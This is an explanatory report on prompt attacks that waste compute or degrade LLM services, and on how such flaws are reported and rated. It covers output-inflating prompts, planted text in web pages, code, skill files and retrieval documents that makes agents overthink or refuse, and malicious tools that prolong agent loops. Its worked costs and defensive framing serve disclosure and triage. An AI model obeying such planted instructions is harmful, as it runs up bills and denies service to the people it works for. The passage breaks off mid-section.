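# Reporting, Ranking and Fixing Prompt Attacks That Only Waste Compute or Degrade an AI Service

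## What is a prompt attack on cost or service, and how are flaws reported?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that read text and continue it. Most people use them over the internet, through services that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google run on expensive shared hardware, and each request takes up some of that hardware's time. A prompt attack on cost or service is an input that makes the model do far more work than the task requires, which raises someone's bill or slows or stops the service. It doesn't give the attacker secrets or dangerous instructions. In their survey of the research, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also define the threat as inputs that cause excessive and unnecessary generation. Security engineers call the property under attack *availability*, so these attacks are called *availability attacks*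 for short.

The idea is older than chatbots. According to the survey, by 2021 researchers had built inputs that made neural networks use extra energy, and others soon found small changes to a sentence that made translation programs produce output up to their maximum length. Modern models can do more with one request, and who pays for that work has also changed.

### How a request becomes cost

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. When a request arrives, the server runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass, called *prefill*, and stores intermediate results for every token in a block of memory called the KV cache. In the next stage, *decode*, the model writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A 2,000-token answer therefore takes about 2,000 passes, compared with one for a prompt of the same length.

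Later passes also take longer, because on each one the server has to read the entire cache back from memory, and the cache grows with the answer (*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, 2026). Still, *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats computation, memory and delay as growing roughly in line with output length, which is accurate enough for judging most reports.

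The cache takes up a surprising amount of room. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size for one request as

M = 2 × L × ℓ × d × (h_kv / h) × b

where L is the number of layers in the model, ℓ the number of tokens so far, d the width of the model's internal vectors, h_kv / h the share of its attention heads that store their own data, and b the bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because each token leaves behind two vectors, a key and a value. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this comes to 128 KiB per token, or about 4 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters may need about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, by the estimate in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). That is around half of what an 80 GB data-centre chip holds.

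This affects other customers because a server works on many requests at once, adding new ones to the batch as old ones finish. One very long request makes every step slower for the whole batch. It also takes up memory that other requests could use, and when memory runs short the server must either run a smaller batch or push some requests out. A single long input can also saturate a processor during prefill, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026).

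Prices follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for the company's most capable generally available model, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 100-token prompt therefore costs less than a tenth of a cent, while 100,000 tokens of output cost $4. People call this kind of gap *amplification*, but the term can mean the ratio of output to input or the ratio of the victim's cost to the attacker's. The example amplifies a thousandfold in the first sense but may not amplify at all in the second, since the account holder pays for both input and output.

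Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these *reasoning tokens*. The customer cannot see them but pays for them as output. In a worked example on OpenAI's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 tokens on reasoning and 300 on the answer, so the customer is billed for roughly 3,300. Customers can cap the total, but if the model hits the cap while it is still reasoning, they pay and get no visible answer. OpenAI therefore suggests that newcomers leave at least 25,000 tokens of room. A cap that high is well above what most requests need, so an attacker can make the model generate many extra tokens before reaching it.

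*Agents* multiply the effect. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. Everything it has read stays in its context and is part of the input at each step. Suppose each of 30 steps adds 2,000 tokens. The agent takes in only 60,000 tokens of new material, but its inputs over the 30 steps total 930,000 tokens, which would cost $7.44 at Fable 5.2's full input price. Caching reduces that to about 65 cents, because the server can reuse stored results for the old material and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for it. Output costs extra, and so do some tools. Anthropic's pricing documentation lists a separate fee for each web search, for instance. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one user request "can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind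 the scenes."

Developers limit how much each customer can use their services. One reason, according to OpenAI's documentation, is that a single heavy customer could slow the service for everyone else. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists separate maximums for requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and most customers also have a monthly spending cap. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests per minute and receive up to 100,000 output tokens per minute, with a spending cap of $500 a month.

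Output at the full permitted rate costs $4 a minute, so a runaway agent could reach the monthly spending cap in about two hours. Anthropic then pauses the organisation's access until the first of the next month, unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. The cap protects the customer from a ruinous bill but causes an outage.

### The terms, and one confusion to avoid

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past the limits its developer set, and the attacker is the person typing. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or a document, and those instructions change what the model does for its user. Some security groups use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which would include jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is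 more useful here because it distinguishes the attacker from the victim.

*Denial of service* (DoS) means making a system too slow or unavailable for its legitimate users. *Denial of wallet* means running up a victim's usage-based bill, even if the service keeps running. Both appear in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of top risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists many companies use as checklists. The entry describes denial of wallet as a high volume of operations that loads costs onto the provider. This is too narrow, because the bill often falls on a business that rents the model, and one expensive request can cost as much as many cheap ones.

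OWASP's 2026 edition moved some way towards this view. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where the attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. The 2025 entry also covers copying a model by querying it at length, which is theft and affects availability only as a side effect.

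A report might use the label "DoS" for two different things. One is an attack on the AI service itself, or on the people who pay for it. The other is a jailbreak that gets a model to help attack someone else's website, for example by writing a program that floods it with traffic. In that case, the harm comes from what the model produced, and a developer will want to know the *capability gain*, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic has safeguards for such misuse, and routes many cybersecurity queries to less capable models when the safeguards flag them. An attack on the AI service's own availability may involve no objectionable output at all. The rest of this report covers only attacks on the AI service and its customers.

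### Three reports

Three invented reports show how much the cases differ.

In Report A, a user has found a prompt that makes their own session run until it reaches its output limit. If the user pays by the token, they pay $4 for 100,000 tokens at Fable 5.2's price. On a free or flat-rate plan, the developer pays for the extra output. Other customers lose a little capacity while the session lasts, but their sessions don't behave any differently.

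In Report B, a prompt injection in a web page's text makes other people's agents spend 20 times the usual tokens, while the answer stays correct. If the job normally takes 5,000 output tokens and costs 20 cents, the page would push that to 100,000 tokens and $4. At that rate, 10,000 visits by agents would cost their owners $40,000 instead of $2,000, and the page's author would pay none of it. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, describe running up a legitimate user's bill in the same way, through polluted documents and code repositories.

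The victims in Report B may take a long time to notice, because the work looks fine. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *overthinking*, where the model stays on task and stops by itself but does unnecessary work. They contrast it with *unbounded drift*, where the model falls into loops or otherwise fails to stop normally, which is easier to spot in the output. Colleagues who never visited the page may also be affected. If a developer sets its limits per organisation, one employee's agent doing this extra work can use up their allowance.

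In Report C, short prompts slow a shared service for everyone. The attacker stays within the request limit, but each request keeps the hardware busy for a long time. Li and colleagues cite a limit of ten requests a minute on some commercial services. Ten requests could produce 3,000 tokens of output or a million, and a limit that counts only requests allows both. The attack harms every customer in the queue, as well as the developer, who loses capacity and perhaps business. The attacker pays for the tokens unless the service is free or the account is stolen.

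Report C is also the hardest of the three to distinguish from an accidental slowdown. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its R1 model, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computing its reasoning would need disrupted the service without any attacker, according to Zhang and colleagues. Someone who says that a prompt caused a slowdown has to show that the service would not have slowed down without it.

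### The life of an ordinary vulnerability report

Outsiders have reported security flaws to software companies for decades, and a common procedure for handling these reports is called *coordinated disclosure*. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes this procedure. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long helped people who find flaws and companies deal with each other. The guide defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy."

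If a photo-editing program freezes when it opens a certain malformed image, the person who discovers the problem is the *finder*, and usually also the reporter. They send the *vendor*, the company that makes or maintains the program, enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors use the same faulty component, the finder can bring in a *coordinator* such as CERT/CC.

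The vendor then *triages* the report. Its staff check whether the flaw is real and within scope, decide how serious it is (often using a numerical score), and settle who should handle it and how soon. The vendor closes some reports at this stage because they are too vague to reproduce or describe a problem it already knows about. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well.

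Both sides normally keep the details private while the vendor works on a fix. This agreed period, called the *embargo*, is meant to deny attackers a head start. It becomes harder to maintain as it gets longer and more parties join, and someone else may find the same flaw independently. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, CERT/CC considers that a strong reason to publish sooner.

When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with an *advisory*, a public notice of what is wrong, which versions are affected and what users should do. The flaw usually also gets a *CVE*, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it. For example, CVE-2019-3874 identifies a Linux kernel flaw that let a program use network memory without the system counting it, which could cause a denial of service. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* page lists it with about 6,000 other vulnerabilities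 under one class of weakness, failure to control the use of a limited resource. Finally, the *deployers*, the people and companies who run the software, have to install the fix.

A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. According to BSA, a software industry association, the terms typically require researchers to delay publication until the vendor has developed, tested and released a fix. A *legal safe harbour* is the vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. This promise is important for availability flaws because the most convincing way to prove that a service can be slowed is to slow it, which could disrupt other users' work.

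An AI service fits this procedure imperfectly. The developer is often both vendor and deployer, so it can change a hosted model without anyone installing anything. But one prompt may work on several companies' models, and the finder has to write to each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a proposed common reporting system, that recipients do not pass reports on by default. They also prefer the term *flaw*, which is broader than vulnerability and covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

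By those definitions, Report B describes a flaw, and also an incident if the page is live and agents have been reading it. Report C describes a flaw if the slowdown is real. Report A is less clear, because the session stopped where the developer had told it to, and the finder would have to say which policy the prompt broke.

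## How much cost or disruption can a prompt cause?

Researchers usually report the effect of these attacks as a multiple of the model's normal output length, such as 30 or 600 times. A multiple can be large just because the normal answer was short, so anyone judging a report also needs to know how many extra tokens the model wrote, who pays for them, and how the extra work affects other customers.

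### Prompts that keep a model writing

A server keeps generating an answer until the model produces a token that marks the end or hits a limit. Some attack prompts are near-gibberish that makes this token less likely. Others are readable problems that lead a reasoning model to keep checking its work. Early inputs that waste a neural network's energy are called *sponge examples*, a term from a 2020 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

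In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues tested their own method on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, through public interfaces. Prompts of only 20 tokens drew answers of about 4,096 tokens, the most the researchers allowed, so the output was about 200 times as long as the input. But at Gemini's price at the time, $10 per million output tokens, such an answer cost 4 cents. Finding a working prompt cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. How long the models would have continued without the cap is unknown.

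These prompts mostly failed on other models. Prompts made for a small DeepSeek model based on Meta's Llama drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, but often more than 4,096 from models trained on the same DeepSeek material. A finder who has broken one model this way has to test related models to know whether they are affected.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, allowed much longer answers and tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their most effective set of prompts averaged 181 tokens and produced an average of 18,759 tokens of output. That is about 16 times the 1,158 tokens the same models used for simple factual questions, and 57% more than the 11,926 they used for problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. The second comparison matters because plenty of people ask such mathematics questions with no intent to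 attack. Output under attack also varied a good deal between models, with GPT-5 averaging about 6,800 tokens and Claude about 24,700.

This matters for Report A, where a user makes their own session run to its limit. A transcript with 20,000 reasoning tokens may show only that the question was hard for the model. The finder needs to compare it with a transcript of an ordinary question of similar difficulty.

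The results of Miao and colleagues vary even more. Their Chatter Attack adds a short passage to a question that makes the model doubt itself from the first words of its answer. On school mathematics problems, the full attack increased the output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many. The full attack uses the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can see only if the developer has released the model. Without them, the increase was 18.5 times. On QwQ-32b, a larger reasoning model, the full attack less than doubled the output on two of the three mathematics sets, partly because that model already wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per problem.

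### What long answers do to a shared server

The effect on other customers depends on how much of the traffic is hostile and on how heavy the ordinary traffic is. Suppose a fraction p of requests come from an attacker, and each takes k times as much work as an ordinary one. The attacker's share of the server's time is then

s = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If one request in ten is hostile and k is 16, hostile requests take 64% of the computing time. Liu and colleagues got 64.3% when they simulated a server with 10% hostile traffic. The server completed 4.3 ordinary requests a minute, down from 8.5. Even 1% hostile traffic took about a fifth of the computing time.

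But the set-up favoured the attacker. The simulated server was one machine with eight data-centre chips, and it handled requests one after another, whereas real servers work on many at once. Lowering the limit on answer length from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the attackers' share to 27.4%. The ordinary users also asked only short factual questions. If they had asked the competition problems instead, k would have been about 1.6, and by the formula 10% hostile traffic would have taken only 15% of the time. A service for casual questions is therefore more exposed, in relative terms, than one whose customers already send it demanding requests.

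*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several older prompt attacks at the same 10% share and found far less harm. The worst added 12% to generation time. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens and ordinarily took about 326, so no attack could make an answer more than about six times as long. The strongest attacks only doubled the time a request took, and ordinary traffic diluted the effect.

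FragToken can raise a bill as a prompt attack does, but it works through a supplier tampering with a model during training so that it builds ordinary words out of smaller fragments. The four models that Wang and colleagues altered used 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens for the same text. The extra cost falls on every request, even without a hostile prompt. Unexplained token use may therefore come from a fault in the supplied model, which changing prompts or web pages will not fix.

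Two groups attacked real servers that they ran themselves. One of them, Miao and colleagues, sent 20 requests a minute, two of them hostile, to a small model on a data-centre chip. The wait for the first token of an answer rose two- to threefold, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to under 60. In a related test, the average wait rose from 22 milliseconds to 40, too small a change for anyone to notice, and the attack filled only 17% of the memory set aside for the KV cache. However, the server had an average of 17 requests in progress instead of two, which is more worrying. Miao and colleagues also report complete failure in extreme cases.

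Li and colleagues make the most dramatic claims. They report that five hostile requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower on a private service with 16 accelerators (chips built for AI work), cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and in some cases made the service fail entirely. They give these figures in their introduction, but their detailed evaluation describes two other machines, so the limits and software of the 16-accelerator service are hard to check.

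The smaller of those machines had four consumer graphics cards and ran a model with 8 billion parameters. It received ten hostile prompts a minute, and each took about four minutes to process. By the time the first answer was finished, about 40 others were in progress, each with its own cache in memory. After about 80 prompts, the machine ran out of memory and many requests failed.

This is the situation in Report C, but the server was very weak. It slowed noticeably even when the researchers capped every answer at 256 tokens, or at most 2,560 tokens a minute for ten answers. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows a single customer about 40 times that. The other machine, with eight data-centre accelerators and a 70-billion-parameter model, is closer to what a company might run for itself. At ten hostile requests a minute, it too eventually collapsed, even with a simple detector for repetitive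 output switched on.

### Planted text that runs up someone else's bill

When an attacker plants text for a model to read, a stranger bears the cost instead of the attacker. The attacker puts an irrelevant problem that takes a lot of work to solve into a page that a model is likely to read, along with some reason to solve it. The model works through the problem in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's real question.

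*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on questions about supplied texts that contained planted problems. The largest increase was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on a set of short factual questions, where reasoning rose from about 160 tokens to 7,440. On a set of murder mysteries, o1's reasoning rose only 6-fold, from 1,300 tokens to 7,710. The planted text added between 6,000 and 7,500 tokens on both sets. The number of tokens it adds hardly depends on what the user asked, so the multiplier mostly reflects how easy the real question was.

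Answers stayed on topic and were usually about as accurate as before. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 84% to 80%.

Newer models were no more resistant. On the same kind of planted text, o3-mini used about 2,200 reasoning tokens and the later GPT-5 used about 3,600. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, $4.40 and $10 per million tokens, the cost per question rose from 1 cent to nearly 4. Anthropic's Fable 5 used about 3,900 tokens, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Text tailored to a particular page increased token use more, and in the worst case GPT-5 went from 560 tokens to about 15,500.

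Planted problems also worked across different developers' models better than the prompts in *ThinkTrap* did. Text prepared for o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than text prepared for DeepSeek-R1 itself. A single page could therefore affect customers of several companies. Altered pictures had a weaker effect, raising reasoning by 1.5 to 2.7 times on three newer models.

Coding agents are a closer match for Report B because they read a lot of other people's material. Kumar and colleagues planted problems in program code, in projects' introductory README files, and in *skill files*, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. The amount of reasoning rose by a factor of between 1.1, in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 12.7, in the open-source agent OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

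Those figures for reasoning can understate the bill. When the planted problem was in program code, Claude Code reasoned only 1.1 times as much as usual, but its total output more than doubled, from about 2,500 tokens to 5,300, because it wrote extra files to work on the problem. With a poisoned skill file, output reached about 10,500 tokens. A finder should therefore report all billed tokens, including those in unrequested files.

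Many companies also connect a model to a *retrieval system*, which searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack on such systems that uses contradictions to prolong the model's reasoning. The attacker only needs to get material into the collection, which may be easy if the collection includes public web pages or customer emails.

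### Planted text that blocks an answer

Planted text can also stop a service from answering without using many tokens. A document might contain material that triggers a model's safety rules, or a statement that the available information is too unreliable to use. If the retrieval system selects that document, the model may refuse to answer, even when the other retrieved documents contain what the user needs.

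Such a request could cost less than normal because a refusal is short, so a monitor that looks for unusual spending would miss it. The useful measurements are how many questions go unanswered, on which subjects, and whether the answers return when someone removes the document. One blocked question about a restaurant's opening hours is trivial, but the same fault could be serious in a hospital's drug-information service.

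Attacks that prolong an answer can also lower its accuracy by accident. The Chatter Attack cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the model reaching its output limit before giving a valid answer. In that case, the customer pays for lengthy reasoning and gets nothing useful. Defences can add to the damage. When Kumar and colleagues had another model filter the supplied documents, one version of their attack left no correct answers.

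### Tools that keep an agent working

A developer can cap the length of each answer, but an agent gives many answers during one job. If the cap is M tokens and the agent takes n steps, its output can reach n × M tokens. An attacker who can make the agent take more steps can therefore increase the total output without exceeding the cap on any one answer.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a malicious tool. Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call a program on another server. The malicious tool delays its result and gets the agent to make more calls, and wordier ones, first. It then returns the correct result, so the job succeeds.

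In a simulator test of six models on 464 tasks, the attack raised output to between 65 and 658 times its normal level. Mistral Large had the highest multiplier, going from 87 tokens per task to 57,255. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters used more tokens, 81,830 per task, although its multiplier was only 315. That takes at least five steps, because each step is capped at 16,384 tokens. On one of the two task sets, Llama did what the attacker wanted and still got a correct result in 96.2% of tasks, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%.

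The victim has to connect the malicious tool first, and the agent has to choose to call it. This is a real obstacle, but a tool that looks useful or copies a trusted one might overcome it. All the original tasks were simple enough to need only one tool, which explains the tiny normal outputs and some of the very large multipliers.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a customer of a business software company. The company charges a subscription and pays a model developer for whatever its agent uses. The customer supplies an extra tool that truthfully reports whether some background process has finished, and asks the agent to confirm completion before it stops. If other activity keeps the process from finishing, the agent keeps checking. Neither the tool nor the request looks harmful alone.

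In all three repetitions of one example, an agent that normally needed five tool calls to set up a message channel made 200, stopping only when it reached its step limit. The largest increase in any test was to about 94 times as many requests. Yu and colleagues used selected tasks and ranked candidate attacks by how many calls they caused, so these results come from a determined search, and we can infer little from them about a typical customer's request.

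The number of calls is also a poor guide to cost, because the input that the agent re-reads grows much faster. Suppose each check adds 200 tokens. Over n checks, the added input totals 200 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, which is 3,000 for five checks and about 4 million for 200. Going from five checks to 200 therefore multiplies the calls by 40 but the re-read input by more than 1,300. At Fable 5.2's full input price, the 200 checks would cost about $32, but with the caching discount they would cost little more than $1. A report that gives only the number of calls doesn't show which of these amounts the company would be charged.

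### Report B in money

The table compares some of these results at one price, Fable 5.2's $40 per million output tokens. The researchers used other models with other prices, so the last column is only for comparison, and it excludes input tokens. The last row is Report B with a fairly small job, in which a web page makes an agent write 40,000 tokens instead of 2,000.

| Test | Normal tokens | Under attack | Multiplier | Extra cost per request |
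|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ten models, compared with simple questions | 1,158 | 18,759 | 16 | $0.70 |
| Miao and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | $0.52 |
| Kumar and colleagues, o1, reasoning only | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | $0.29 |
| Kumar and colleagues, Claude Code, skill file | 2,495 | 10,545 | 4 | $0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $2.29 |
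| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | $3.26 |
| Report B | 2,000 | 40,000 | 20 | $1.52 |

The attack on Claude Code has the smallest multiplier and still costs more per request than the 46-fold attack on o1.

For Report B, suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day and read the page on every request. Normally they would write 20 million tokens a day, for $800. Under attack they would write 400 million, for $16,000. The attack would therefore cost the company $15,200 a day, or $456,000 over a 30-day month. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues list for GPT-5, it would cost $3,800 a day.

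If the company had capped its monthly spending at $30,000, a quarter above its normal bill of $24,000, the attack would use up the full amount in less than two days, and the company's agents would then stop working.

The assumption that every request reads the page does most of the work here. In general the extra daily cost is

N × f × Δ × c

where N is the number of requests, f the fraction that read the page, Δ the extra tokens each time and c the price per token. If one request in a hundred reads it, the loss falls from $15,200 a day to $152. So the page's reach matters as much as its effect on a single agent, and a finder who has tested only their own agent has measured Δ but not f.

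An extra 38,000 tokens per visit is also more than planted text alone has produced in the tests above. The worst case in *OverThink* was about 15,500 reasoning tokens. If Fable 5.2 responded as Fable 5 did, with about 3,900 reasoning tokens, the company would lose at most $1,560 a day, with all 10,000 requests affected. The malicious tool server exceeded 38,000 tokens, so Report B is believable if the page can make an agent take a long series of steps. A triager would want to see the log of those steps before accepting the larger figure.

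### From private servers to large services

No one in these studies tried to slow down a commercial service. Li and colleagues sent only limited trial queries to commercial models, within the published usage rules, and ran their stress tests only on machines they had permission to overload. This was responsible, but it means that the evidence on commercial models concerns the length of individual answers, while the evidence of collapse comes from small private servers.

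Most of the differences between a large provider and those servers help the provider. It can spread requests over many machines, move work away from a busy one, and limit each customer's tokens as well as requests. If five hostile requests a minute can disable one server, an attacker would need 5,000 a minute to disable a provider with 1,000 such servers and evenly spread traffic. If each request produces 32,000 tokens, the attack would produce 160 million tokens a minute and cost $6,400 a minute at Fable 5.2's price. Under Anthropic's limits for its lowest standard tier, the attacker would also need about 1,600 organisations' accounts, and each would soon reach its monthly spending cap.

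This arithmetic is rough, and an attacker can reduce the money and traffic needed. Stolen accounts, free tiers and flat-rate plans remove most of the cost. If a provider is already near capacity at a busy hour, an attacker would only have to use up what is left. Traffic may also be concentrated on one popular model that runs on far fewer machines than the provider owns. Only the provider knows its spare capacity and how many machines run each model, and an outside finder can't safely test either.

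The private-server results apply much more directly to a university, hospital or small company that runs an open model on a few of its own machines. Such an operator may have no second server to take over when the first one fills up. Attacks that run up a customer's bill work just as well on a provider with ample capacity, which will keep serving the expensive requests and charging for them.

Researchers staged every attack described here on their own systems or through their own accounts, so the results don't show how often real attacks happen or the total losses they cause. Liu and colleagues do cite a real cost, though it came from ordinary use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked that users' politeness to ChatGPT was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars" in extra computing.

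## How does ordinary software security handle flaws that only slow or stop a service?

Software companies usually rate a flaw that only stops a program below one that lets an attacker steal data or take control of a machine. But a few denial-of-service flaws have led rival companies to work together in secret for months, while critics have dismissed others as noise. Microsoft publishes its rules for rating Windows flaws, with examples that show how it tells serious denial-of-service flaws from minor ones.

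### Microsoft's rules for Windows

Microsoft rates security flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, with separate tables for servers and client software (mostly programs on a person's own computer). Neither table lists any denial-of-service flaw as Critical, the level for flaws that let an attacker run their own code or gain powers they shouldn't have.

For a server, a triager can reach a rating in four steps:

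1. Check how easy the attack is. An Important flaw must need only a small quantity of data, or some other simple and reliable method.
2. Check whether the attacker has to keep connections open for the effect to last. If so, the flaw is Moderate.
3. Check whether the attacker has to log in. Microsoft generally rates a flaw higher if anyone can use it anonymously.
4. Check what state the server is left in. If a service has failed or the machine has crashed, the DoS is *persistent*. If the server recovers by itself, the DoS is *temporary*, and the rating depends on amplification, which here means a long outage in return for a little traffic.

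| Attacker | Effect | Rating | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Persistent | Important | One malicious packet crashes the system |
| Anonymous | Temporary, with amplification | Important | A few packets take a web server down for a minute or longer |
| Anonymous | Temporary, without amplification | Moderate | Remote users open sessions and keep them open until none are left |
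| Logged in | Persistent, on a high-value machine | Important | A user stops the server that handles an organisation's logins |
| Logged in | Persistent, elsewhere | Moderate | A user crashes a mail server with a specific message |
| Logged in | Temporary, with amplification | Moderate | A database user takes up the whole processor for a few minutes |

The table has no row for a logged-in user who temporarily slows a server without amplification, which would describe many heavy but legitimate customers. Microsoft also makes an exception for *virtual machines*, which let several customers share one computer as if each had their own. If one customer's virtual machine can stop the shared computer or another customer's virtual machine, Microsoft rates the flaw Important.

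Report C, in which short prompts slow a shared AI service, shows how the steps work. The attacker needs an account, each short prompt causes a lot of work, and the service recovers afterwards. This closely matches the database example, so the flaw would be Moderate. If the service accepted prompts without a login, the flaw would be Important. But if the server also dropped each answer as soon as the connection closed, the attacker would have to hold connections open, and the rating would return to Moderate. A triager could also argue for Important by analogy with virtual machines, because one customer is disrupting others.

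When an attack needs the victim to do something, such as open a file, Microsoft usually rates it with its client table instead of its server table. The client rating depends mostly on what it takes to recover. A web page that damages Windows so badly that it has to be reinstalled is Important. A Word document that crashes the whole machine is Moderate. A picture that crashes a photo viewer is Low, because the user only has to restart the viewer. A Bluetooth attack can also be Important if it takes down a machine with default settings, needs nothing from the user, and leaves no trail that could be used to identify and punish the attacker. By this traceability standard, someone who attacks an AI service through a paid account is less worrying than someone who plants text on a web page.

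Report A, where a user's own session runs to its limit, would be rated Low at most. Report B is harder to rate because the agent finishes its job and doesn't need a restart, and neither table has a row for a larger bill.

Microsoft says these ratings describe the worst theoretical outcome of an attack. A flaw therefore doesn't get a lower rating just because nobody has exploited it yet.

Microsoft decides whether to issue a fix based on the flaw's severity rating and whether it violates the goal of a security feature or a *security boundary*, a separation between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees. If it does and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. Otherwise, it will normally consider the flaw only for the next version of Windows.

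This could rule out many DoS flaws. Microsoft defines ten boundaries for Windows, and their goals cover who may access or tamper with code and data, not whether anything keeps running. For virtual machines, for instance, the goal is that one guest can't access or tamper with another's code and data. But in its severity table, Microsoft counts a guest that only stops another guest as having defeated that boundary. In practice, Microsoft seems to treat availability as part of the boundary, at least where one customer can harm another.

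### Online services

For its online services, Microsoft instead bases severity on how sensitive the exposed data is, and also considers how easy the attack is. Only a few of its dozens of examples involve DoS. A flaw that lets an attacker stop a server by sending it malformed data is rated Moderate. A missing length check that breaks a web form until the user refreshes the page is rated Low. For other DoS flaws, Microsoft says only that some that need few attacker resources "may be serviced after a case-by-case evaluation."

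Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but it runs these services itself. It can block an account, restart a server or add capacity without waiting for customers to install anything, so a flaw in the code is less likely to leave customers without a remedy. Someone running a vulnerable Windows server depends much more on the patch.

Under the vaguer rules for online services, a finder can't predict the rating. Under the Windows rules, two people with the same evidence would probably reach the same rating, or at least know which step they disagreed about. Most AI models are online services, so the vaguer rules are the closer precedent for them, although Microsoft has separate rules for AI flaws.

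### Why Django lowered its rating

Django is a free framework for building websites in Python, and volunteers handle its security reports. In September 2025, Django's policy rated denial-of-service (DoS) flaws Moderate, the same as attacks that run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The current policy rates DoS flaws Low, but Django may raise one to Moderate if an attacker doesn't need to log in, the default settings are vulnerable, and the flaw causes a severe slowdown or an outage.

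The change showed up in 2026 releases. In February, Django gave a Moderate rating to a flaw in which repeated headers, the labelled lines at the start of a web request, took more and more time to process. By May, it was giving a Low rating to a flaw that could load large files into memory. The two flaws differ, but the old policy would have rated both Moderate.

A post about the February releases helps explain why Django's security team might have wanted a lower rating. Almost every report had become a variation on an earlier flaw, and duplicates arrived nearly every day. The team believed that reporters were using language models to generate these reports. Many were technically plausible, which made them slow to dismiss. Each security release also interrupts the work of the volunteers and everyone who uses Django, so the team was considering fixing more low-severity flaws in public, like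 ordinary bugs.

Django also limits the size of the input a report can use to demonstrate a flaw. The headers and address of a web request must stay under about 8,000 bytes, because normal web servers already reject longer ones. The body must stay under 2.5 MB, Django's default limit. Text passed to Django's page templates must stay under 100 KB. The policy notes that the complete works of Shakespeare are about 3.5 million bytes, and almost no website needs to show that much in one request. If a problem appears only when a site sets unusually large but still reasonable limits, Django asks for a public ticket instead of a private report.

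These limits prevent many arguments. Any program slows down if someone gives it enough work, so a finder has to show that a reasonable amount of input causes an unreasonable amount of work under normal settings. An AI developer could apply the same principle by publishing the answer lengths and step counts it considers normal, and Report A would then probably fail.

### Two flaws that needed secret coordination

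KeyTrap was a very serious DoS flaw affecting DNS, the system that turns names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Programs called resolvers look up these addresses, and many check digital signatures on the answers under a standard called DNSSEC. The standard called for resolvers to try every key that might fit and every signature they received, so that they wouldn't reject a good answer by mistake. With k possible keys and s signatures, a resolver might have to make k × s checks.

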